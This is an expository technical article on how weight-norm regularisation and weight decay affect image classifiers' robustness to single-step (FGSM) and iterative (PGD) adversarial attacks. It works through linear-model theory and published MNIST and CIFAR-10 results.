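# How weight-norm regularisation affects neural network robustness to single-step and iterative adversarial attacks

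## Weight penalties and gradient attacks: the basic concepts

A neural network that classifies images turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of multiplications, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the labels badly. Engineers often add a norm penalty to the loss. This term grows with the size of the weights, measured by a norm (a rule that assigns one length to many numbers). It is usually meant to stop the network from fitting accidents of its training images. It may also help protect against small, deliberate changes to a picture, which can often make a network misclassify it. Such changes might affect the scores less when the weights are smaller or fewer.

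Researchers test that idea by attacking networks, and the answer can depend on the attack. Suppose a team trains two copies of a classifier, one with a weight penalty and one without, and the penalised copy classifies more images correctly under a single-step attack. That advantage may disappear under an attack that takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the direction before each one. If it does, the penalty helped against the single-step attack, which takes little computation, but not against much else.

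### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the altered pictures their name, adversarial examples, and managed to produce one for every image they tried. The definition now in use has three conditions. Write $g_1(x),\dots,g_K(x)$ for the scores, or logits, that a network gives the $K$ classes, and take an image $x$ that the network correctly assigns to class $c$. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an altered image $z$ is adversarial if

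$$\arg\max_k g_k(z)\neq c,\qquad d(x,z)\le \varepsilon,\qquad z\in[0,1]^n .$$

The prediction is wrong, the change is no larger than $\varepsilon$, and every one of the $n$ pixel values is still a legal one. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. It means nothing until someone says how to measure the distance $d$, and three measures dominate the literature:

- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel value: $\max_i |x_i-z_i|$
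- $L_2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance: $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-z_i)^2}$
- $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ at all

The $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms rank changes to an image differently. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 0.1 in $L_\infty$, 2.8 in $L_2$ and 784 in $L_0$. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these measures matches human perception exactly.

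Budgets are also given on two pixel scales, 0 to 255 and 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common $L_\infty$ budget is 8 on the first scale, or about 0.031 on the second. For MNIST, where the pixels are nearly all black or white, 0.3 on the second scale is common. A budget above 0.5 on that scale no longer makes sense, because the attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

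Most of the attacks below assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini and Wagner regard this as conservative but realistic, since an attacker without access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attacker might find adversarial examples that the tested attack missed.

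### One step or many

The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it has one entry per pixel, whose sign shows whether making that pixel brighter or darker raises the loss. FGSM moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, by the whole budget. If the loss were linear in the input within that budget, no other change of the same $L_\infty$ size would raise it more. Real networks are not linear, so the method is an approximation, but it is good enough that at $\varepsilon=0.25$ it raised a maxout network's error on MNIST to 89.4%.

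An iterative attack allows for the bending by recomputing the gradient as it goes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the FGSM step repeatedly with a small step size and clipped the result after each step to stay within budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same scheme from a random starting point, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

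$$x^{0}=x+\zeta,\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The random offset $\zeta$ lies anywhere within the budget, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this means clipping each pixel to the range from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$. For an $L_2$ budget, the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the total change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. Because the start is random, an attacker can run PGD several times on one image and keep the best result.

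The number of steps varies from paper to paper. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 (out of 255) per step and took the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ steps, which is ten at a budget of 8. At the same budget, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2, taking seven during training and up to twenty in testing. The choice affects measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist PGD correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

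The attack gap is the difference between a network's robust accuracy under a single-step attack and under an iterative attack with the same norm and budget. For that network, the gap is 6.1 percentage points against seven steps and 10.3 against twenty, so it is hard to interpret a gap without knowing the step count. Some gap is normal in a deep network, but a very large one can be a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to lead the attacker to nearby adversarial examples. More steps don't always make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, and that a badly chosen step size can make a network look more robust than it is.

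DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attacks also recur in the literature. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the smallest change that alters the label. It replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, moves the input to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On a small MNIST network, it needed perturbations a fifth the size of FGSM's. The Carlini–Wagner attacks also look for the smallest successful change, with a separate version for each of the three distances. The Carlini–Wagner loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, compares the logits $z$ directly and is positive when a wrong class has a higher logit than the right one. The attacks succeeded on every image against networks defended by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

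AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which searches for a minimal change; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and 13 of the classifiers had robust accuracy over 10% lower than reported.

### The penalties

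With a norm penalty, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(\theta,x_j,y_j)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where the first part is the average loss over $N$ training images, $\Omega$ measures the weights and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much that measure counts. (Weight normalisation, despite its name, is something else: it rewrites the weights in terms of a length and a direction and adds nothing to the loss.) The penalties differ in what $\Omega$ is.

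Two layers, each a 100 by 100 weight matrix, illustrate the differences. Layer A has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it passes its input through unchanged. Layer B has all 10,000 weights equal to 0.1.

| Penalty | $\Omega$ for a weight matrix $W$ | Target | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | $\sum_{ij} W_{ij}^2$ | magnitude | 100 | 100 |
| L1 | $\sum_{ij} \lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ | sparsity, weight by weight | 100 | 1,000 |
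| Spectral norm | $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ | magnitude, as largest stretch | 1 | 10 |
| Orthogonality | $\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert_F^2$ | magnitude, every stretch near 1 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Group lasso (rows) | $\sum_{r} \lVert W_{r}\rVert_2$ | sparsity, row by row | 100 | 100 |
| Nuclear norm | $\sum_k \sigma_k(W)$ | rank | 100 | 10 |

The $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm. An L2 penalty has the same value for layers A and B, although B can enlarge a perturbation tenfold and A cannot enlarge one at all. This is a reason to penalise the spectral norm directly, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested something similar in 2013. An orthogonality constraint goes further and holds all the singular values near 1, so that the layer barely stretches or shrinks any vector. The table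 gives its soft form, a penalty on the squared entries of $W^\top W-I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

An L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero with a force proportional to the weight, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. An L1 penalty pulls with the same force however small the weight is, so it takes many weights all the way to zero. Group lasso does the same to whole groups of weights, such as the rows of a matrix or the filters of a convolutional layer. It penalises the sum of the groups' unsquared lengths, which sends every weight in a group to zero if the group contributes too little. The nuclear norm applies the L1 penalty to a matrix's singular values. A matrix with few nonzero singular values has low rank, meaning that it responds to only a few directions of its input. Low rank is distinct from sparsity, since layer A has full rank even though 99% of its weights are zero,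 and layer B has rank one with no zero weights.

Weight decay, the most common method of all, is strictly speaking a training rule and not a penalty. It shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_t-\alpha\nabla f_t(\theta_t),$$

with $f_t$ the loss on the current batch of images and $\alpha$ the learning rate. For plain gradient descent this is the same thing as adding $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss with $\lambda'=\lambda/\alpha$, because the gradient of that term is $\lambda'\theta$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the equivalence fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight by its typical past size. If the L2 term is part of the loss, Adam rescales its gradient along with everything else, and weights with large gradients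 shrink less than the others. No choice of $\lambda'$ repairs this. Their variant AdamW keeps the shrinking step outside the rescaling, so that all weights decay at the same rate.

Even then the decay coefficient does not fix the size of the weights by itself. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, derives the length at which the weights settle late in training, on the assumption that each update is by then independent of the weights. With decay $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $C$ the average squared length of an update before scaling by $\gamma$, shrinkage and growth balance at

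$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2\approx\frac{\gamma C}{2\lambda}.$$

Doubling the learning rate therefore has about the same effect on the squared norm as halving the decay. The optimiser also affects which norm the decay controls. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show that decay acts as an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, as a ceiling of $1/\lambda$ on the largest single weight under Lion, and as the same ceiling on the spectral norm of each matrix under Muon. Their analysis suggests that AdamW has the same ceiling as Lion, but they do not prove that training converges there. Two robustness papers that both report "weight decay $10^{-4}$" may thus have constrained their networks in quite different ways.

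### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training uses only unmodified images, and without a weight penalty it offers very little protection. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way reached 99.2% accuracy on clean digits but 6.4% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3.

Adversarial training attacks the training images afresh at every step and fits the network to the results. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum,

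$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where the inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so an attack stands in for it: FGSM in single-step adversarial training, PGD in the iterative kind. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used an even mixture of clean and FGSM images, brought the error of their maxout network on FGSM examples down from 89.4% to 17.9%. The test attack there was the same one the network had trained on.

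Norm penalties can be added to either standard or adversarial training. In standard training, the loss has no adversarial term, so any robustness beyond the unpenalised baseline must come from the penalty. Adversarial training itself has a much stronger effect on robustness than the penalty does, which makes the penalty's contribution harder to isolate.

### The first test of weight decay

Szegedy and colleagues ran the earliest test in the paper that named adversarial examples. They trained three linear softmax classifiers, with no hidden layers, on MNIST, varying only the coefficient of a squared penalty on the weights. They then used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to look for the smallest change that would fool each model, and recorded the average distortion needed to reduce training accuracy to zero. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from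 0 to 1. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives the $L_2$ distance.

| Decay coefficient | Training error | Test error | Mean minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| $1$ | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |

Stronger weight decay made the models harder to fool but less accurate. The first increase in decay seems worthwhile, since it raised the distortion needed to fool the model by about 60% and test error by only two percentage points. The second increase raised the required distortion by another 40% but more than doubled the error. Szegedy and colleagues included the extreme setting to see whether adversarial examples would still exist there, and found that they did.

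The result is only indirect evidence about how weight decay affects robustness to one-step and ten-step attacks. L-BFGS is an iterative method, so the gain held against a many-step attack, but the boundaries between classes in a linear model are flat, so recomputing the gradient helps an attacker little. The paper also reports two networks with hidden layers. Fooling them took distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, and their test errors were about 1.6%. Both used the same weak decay, so they don't show what stronger decay would have done.

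A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues tried a weight penalty on a deeper model, a maxout network, with poor results. With an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, training error stayed above 5%, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018), later work mostly cited such preliminary findings and did not consider weight decay as a defence. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) returned to the question by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with a weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and again with $10^{-1}$. Fooling the second network required perturbations with a larger $L_2$ norm, which looked more like meaningful changes to the digit. The article concluded that high weight decay is "clearly not the panacea" but does help, "at least in simple setups".

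## Linear classifiers: exact results

For a linear classifier with two classes, the strongest attack has a formula, so the effect of a weight penalty follows from algebra. The classifier has one weight per pixel and gives an image $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$. It predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and class $-1$ if negative. The margin, $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, is the score multiplied by the correct label $y$, and it is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

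### How much an attack lowers the margin

An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do, so the most damaging choice is to move pixel $i$ by $-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. That lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ at each pixel and by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in total. Under an $L_2$ budget, the pixels share one allowance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of $w\cdot\delta$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ lies along $w$. Hence

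$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2 .$$

In general, by Hölder's inequality, an attacker with an $L_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the margin $m$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$ and the $L_q$ norm is called the dual of the $L_p$ norm. The smallest change that flips the prediction therefore has $L_p$ size $m/\lVert w\rVert_q$, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a normalised margin.

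The $L_1$ norm of the weights has one term per pixel, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the weights have average magnitude $a$ and the image has $n$ pixels, an $L_\infty$ attacker can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, with $a = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the reduction is 3.9, enough to lower a logistic regression model's confidence in the right answer from 98% to 50%.

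FGSM finds this worst case in one step. The logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, always falls as the margin rises, so its input gradient is $-y\,w$ times a positive number. That number depends on the image but doesn't affect the signs of the entries, which are all FGSM uses. The signs are the same at every step of an iterative attack, so it reaches the same perturbation if it takes enough steps. Both attacks still find the worst case when pixels are clipped to legal values, because the attacker still chooses each pixel separately.

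A two-class linear model therefore has no attack gap. With more classes, a linear model can have a small gap because the best attack concentrates on one rival class, while the gradient of the usual loss blends the weights of all the rivals. Any gap in a deep network must also come from something nonlinear, which makes the gradient at the original image a poor guide to the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

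A four-pixel example shows how much the choice of norm matters. One classifier puts equal weights on all the pixels, and another uses only the first pixel. Both classify an image correctly with a margin of 0.3, and the attacker's budget is 0.2.

| | Dense: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Sparse: (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| $L_1$ norm of the weights | 2 | 1 |
| Margin before the attack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
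| Margin after the $L_\infty$ attack | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin after the $L_2$ attack | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The $L_\infty$ attack removes 0.4 from the dense classifier's margin, enough to change its prediction, but only 0.2 from the sparse one's. The $L_2$ attack removes 0.2 from both. An $L_2$ penalty has the same value for the two classifiers, so it does not favour the sparse one. With 784 pixels, two weight vectors of equal $L_2$ norm can differ in $L_1$ norm by a factor of up to 28.

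The example assumes that both classifiers start with the same margin, but whether they do depends on the images. If all four pixels of the image equal 0.15, the dense classifier still has a margin of 0.3, but the sparse one, which uses only one pixel, has a margin of 0.15. Both then withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.15, but the sparse classifier withstands $L_2$ changes only half as large as the dense one does. Sparsity helps against $L_\infty$ attacks only if it lowers the $L_1$ norm by a larger factor than it lowers the margin.

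### Why smaller weights alone change nothing

Halving $w$ and $b$ halves every margin and also halves the amount by which an attacker can reduce it. The boundary between the classes stays where it was, so every attack succeeds on the same images as before. If a norm penalty makes a linear classifier more robust, it must therefore turn or move the boundary. It can do this because the size of the weights affects how much each training image contributes to the loss relative to the others.

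*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* works this out by writing the margin as $\lVert w\rVert_2\,y\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed Euclidean distance from the image to the boundary. The norm then acts as a multiplier inside the loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2\,y\,d(x)})$. If it is very large, correctly classified images contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on the errors. If it is very small, the loss is close to a straight line,

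$$\ln 2-\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2\;y\,d(x),$$

and every image counts equally, however safely it is classified already. Minimising the average loss then amounts to maximising the average distance between the images and the boundary. For two classes of equal size, that average is

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \mu_{+}-\mu_{-}\rVert_2\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average images of the two classes and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the line joining them. It is largest at $\theta=0$, where the boundary is perpendicular to that line, as in a classifier that assigns each image to the nearer average. Strong L2 decay pushes the boundary towards this position. Weak decay lets it tilt to catch a few stray training images, which can bring it very close to all the others.

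The article tested the account with support vector machines, linear classifiers trained with a similar loss, on every pair of MNIST digits at 81 strengths of L2 regularisation. Training error was lowest when regularisation was weak, average distance was highest when it was strong, and test error was lowest in between. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) measured the angle and found that it grew almost linearly with the logarithm of a parameter that weakens regularisation. The tilt improved performance at first, but the last three tenfold increases in the parameter produced only overfitting, so a linear model with too little weight decay loses robustness without performing better.

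Average distance is only a rough measure of robust accuracy. It can rise because images that were already safe move further from the boundary, and it ignores the constant $b$. In the MNIST test, extreme regularisation left $b$ badly adjusted and produced very high error rates, even though the average distance was greatest.

In adversarial training, an $L_2$ attacker moves each image a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary, so the loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert_2\,(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon)})$. Galloway and colleagues describe this as translating the data, whereas weight decay scales the loss. They argue that weight decay is safer because too much of it only causes underfitting. A large $\varepsilon$ can put most of the training images on the wrong side of the boundary. Their model failed to train with a perturbation budget of 0.5, though a budget that large can turn any image grey.

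### The L1 term inside and outside the loss

For an $L_\infty$ budget, FGSM training and an L1 penalty look very similar:

$$\underbrace{\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)}\big)}_{\text{FGSM training}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1}_{\text{L1 penalty}} .$$

Differentiating shows that the penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with constant force $\lambda$, whereas in FGSM training the force from each image is $\varepsilon p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class after the attack. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, this force is only 0.0045 for an image with a margin of 4 after the attack, 0.125 for one on the boundary after the attack, and nearly 0.25 for one far on the wrong side.

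Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that adversarial training can stop shrinking the weights once the model is confident enough, while L1 decay continues even when the margin is already good. They therefore called L1 decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. They expected the mismatch to grow with the number of classes, because L1 decay treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, when in fact the attacker must use a single change to the image against all of them. They argued that decay overestimates the possible damage even more in a deep network, so its coefficient has to be much smaller than $\varepsilon$. In their maxout test, even a coefficient of $\varepsilon/100$ was too large.

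Galloway and colleagues replied that the pull fades only if the model classifies attacked images confidently and correctly, which seldom happens when the attack budget is large. When they trained logistic regression on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon=0.25$, the loss stayed in its linear region for most of the run. In that region, $p$ is close to 1, and FGSM training is nearly the same as an L1 penalty with $\lambda=\varepsilon$. By the time the model left it, few nonzero weights remained. They also pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried L1 decay only on the maxout network, not on the logistic regression their argument was about.

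Both accounts can be right, since they concern different budgets. If the classes are far enough apart for a linear model to separate the attacked images, the pull fades. For this case, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that adversarial training by gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin after the attack, among weight vectors of $L_2$ norm 1. Standard training on separable data tends instead to the direction with the largest worst-case margin before any attack.

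Feng and Paudice give a dataset small enough to solve by hand. It has two images of two pixels each, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in class $+1$. The classifier has no constant term, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.25. Standard training tends to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which withstands changes of up to 0.42 per pixel. Adversarial training tends to (1, 0), which withstands 0.5. The attacker can erase the second pixel of the first image, so a weight on that pixel does not help in the worst case. The L1 term in the loss therefore makes the classifier sparse without a separate penalty. Convergence is extremely slow, with the distance to the final direction shrinking like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

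### A test on handwritten 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues reused a task from the original FGSM paper, in which logistic regression classifies MNIST digits as 3s or 7s and the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25. They initialised some models with random weights and others with the average 3 minus the average 7, which they call expert initialisation and which is the direction that strong L2 decay favours. Because FGSM is optimal against these linear models, no iterative attack with the same budget could produce a higher error rate.

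| Training | Error on clean images | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No decay (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Expert initialisation alone | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Expert initialisation, then L2 decay, $\lambda=0.05$ | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 decay, $\lambda=3.25$ | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 decay, $\lambda=3.25$ | about 4% | 43% |
| Random start, L1 decay, $\lambda=32$ | not given | 25% |
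| FGSM training, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay had a large effect and reduced accuracy on clean images by about 2.4 percentage points. The 59% figure is weaker evidence for decay than it seems, because the initialisation alone had already brought the error down to about 60%. The models with random starts are better evidence. L2 decay took one of them to 64%, close to the result for the average-image direction, as the scaling argument predicts. L1 decay did 21 points better at about the same clean error, as one would expect from the $L_1$ norm in the attacker's formula. With a much larger coefficient, L1 decay even beat FGSM training, though without a clean error rate it is hard to say how much accuracy on clean images it lost.

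An error rate of 43% is still poor for a choice between two digits. A budget of 0.25 is half of what would turn an image uniformly grey, and the FGSM change against the model with expert initialisation resembles an actual digit. Galloway and colleagues found some of the altered images ambiguous to the human eye.

They nevertheless preferred L2 decay to L1, because strong L1 decay left models vulnerable to an $L_0$ attack. This attack set a small number of pixels to white at the positions of the largest positive and negative weights. With around 20 of the 784 pixels changed, the model trained on FGSM examples did no better than guessing, and models trained with strong L1 decay shared this weakness because their weights were similar. The model with no defence resisted this attack but not FGSM, and the model with expert initialisation and L2 decay was reasonably robust to both.

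Changing one pixel by the full range from 0 to 1 can remove at most $|w_i|$ from the margin, so an attacker limited to a few pixels changes those with the largest weights. In the four-pixel example, one such change can remove 0.5 from the dense classifier's margin and 1 from the sparse one's. Concentrating the weights on a few pixels therefore makes a classifier less robust to large changes in a few pixels, although it improves robustness to small changes across all pixels.

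### Sparsity under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general link between sparse weights and robustness. Their first theorem concerns two equally common classes that the classifier gets right equally often, with accuracy $t$. It uses two measures of robustness. The first, $r_2$, is the average Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. The second, $r_\infty$, is accuracy under FGSM. If $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ are the average correctly classified images of each class, then

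$$r_2=\frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})}{\lVert w\rVert_2},\qquad r_\infty\le\frac t2\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})}{\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}.$$

The equation for $r_2$ favours weights that point along the difference between the two class means. This difference is usually dense, and the equation gives no advantage to sparse weights. The equation for $r_\infty$ has the $L_1$ norm in its denominator, so lowering that norm raises $r_\infty$ if the numerator stays the same.

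But it is only an upper limit. An image survives the attack if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, and Guo and colleagues bound the share of such images with Markov's inequality, which uses only the average margin. Suppose that two classifiers have the weights from the four-pixel example, classify every unattacked image correctly and have an average margin of 0.3. At a budget of 0.2, the limit is 75% for the dense classifier and 150% for the sparse one, which is uninformative because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The sparse classifier's higher limit does not guarantee that it is more accurate under attack. A second theorem gives upper limits of the same form for more than two classes, and the result for $r_2$ is then no longer an equation.

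The accompanying experiment is more persuasive than the bound. Guo and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers to tell MNIST 1s from 7s, with a clean accuracy of 99.17%, and ten more to classify all ten digits, with 92.26%. They then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained, until more than 99% of the weights were gone. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy under FGSM tended to rise as the weights became sparser, while robustness to $L_2$ attacks stayed level or fell slightly. In the two-digit task, the average distance needed for a DeepFool attack fell about half a percent after the first round of pruning, from 2.0103 to 2.0009, and the Carlini–Wagner attack showed a similar decline. Both kinds of robustness fell once pruning began to reduce clean accuracy.

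Pruning differs from an L1 penalty because it removes the small weights, and retraining can then enlarge the others. The results still fit the dual-norm formula. In this linear setting, sparsity clearly helped only against the $L_\infty$ attacks.

### Which penalty suits which attack

The formula suggests penalising the dual norm of the attack, so L1 for $L_\infty$ attacks and L2 for $L_2$ attacks. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, examined that advice for linear classifiers adversarially trained with an added penalty. They assumed random Gaussian inputs, labels from an unknown linear rule, and very large numbers of pixels $d$ and training examples $n$ in a fixed ratio, and derived exact formulas for the error on new data.

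The robust error is the ordinary error plus the share of images that the model classifies correctly until the attacker changes them. Without label noise, the ordinary error equals $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The second part depends on $\theta$ and on $\varepsilon$ times the ratio of the weights' dual norm to their $L_2$ norm. For an $L_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is the $L_1$ norm, and this ratio differed by a factor of two between the dense and sparse classifiers above. Rescaling the weights changes neither $\theta$ nor the ratio.

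Vilucchio and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $L_\infty$ attacks and found that an L1 penalty beats an L2 penalty when the attack budget $\varepsilon$ is large and training data are scarce. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and very few examples per pixel, the second part of the error went to zero under an L1 penalty but not under the alternatives. For inputs like these, L2 is the natural choice when there is no attack. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the best exponent $r$ in a penalty of the form $\sum_i|w_i|^r$ fell gradually from 2 to 1, so neither L1 nor L2 was best at intermediate budgets.

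A separate bound, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, helps to explain when the choice matters. It limits how much worse the robust error can be on new images than in training, and it contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\times\big(\text{the largest dual norm that the penalty allows}\big).$$

The term is large when the budget is large or there are few examples, and a penalty on the dual norm controls it directly. In the paper's MNIST test of the prediction, which used 0s against 1s, the L1 penalty again did best against an $L_\infty$ attack. However, the task is so easy that the robust errors were all around 1% or lower, so the penalties could differ only slightly.

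*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compared bounds for the two penalties and found that the better one depends on whether the images and the true weights are sparse (mostly zero) or dense, so L1 is not always the right choice even for $L_\infty$ attacks.

| | Sparse images | Dense images |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse true weights | Similar for tiny budgets, L1 better for larger ones | L1 better |
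| Dense true weights | L2 better | Similar |

The L2 penalty has the lower error bound when the true rule uses every pixel but each image has only a few nonzero ones. The attack then adds about the same amount to both bounds, but the L2 bound depends on the $L_2$ length of the images, which is small when most pixels are zero. Because these are upper bounds, the true errors may be ordered differently, but Tsilivis and colleagues ran simulations that agreed with the comparison.

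The same paper shows that training without a penalty can still favour solutions with small norms, and that the optimiser affects which norm is favoured. On separable data, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the smallest $L_2$ norm, while coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, favours a small $L_1$ norm. In simulations without an attacker, the two generalised about equally well. In adversarial training against $L_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent had the larger gap between robust accuracy on training data and on new data. An experiment that compares "no penalty" with an $L_2$ penalty may therefore be comparing a weak bias towards small $L_2$ norms with a strong one.

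*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) showed for Gaussian inputs that an explicit L2 penalty reduces robust error even when every training label is correct and the model has many more weights than examples. For linear regression, the paper splits the learned weights into a part along the true weights and a part at right angles to them, which is useless for prediction but can be exploited by an attacker. Increasing the penalty shrank the useless part faster than it damaged the useful one. The best penalty was close to zero without an attacker, because errors in both parts then count equally. An attack makes the useless part count for more, so a larger penalty helped. An L2 penalty was also better than none for classifiers adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, although L2 is not the dual norm of the attack.

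### What linear models cannot settle

These experiments cannot show whether a gain against FGSM would also hold against PGD, because the two attacks are equivalent on a linear classifier with two classes. That equivalence does not hold for deep networks. A linear score also has the same gradient at every image, so an attacker can reduce the margin by the same amount everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can be flat around each training image and still give different images different outputs. The high error rates on 3s and 7s therefore do not establish a limit on what a deep network could achieve.

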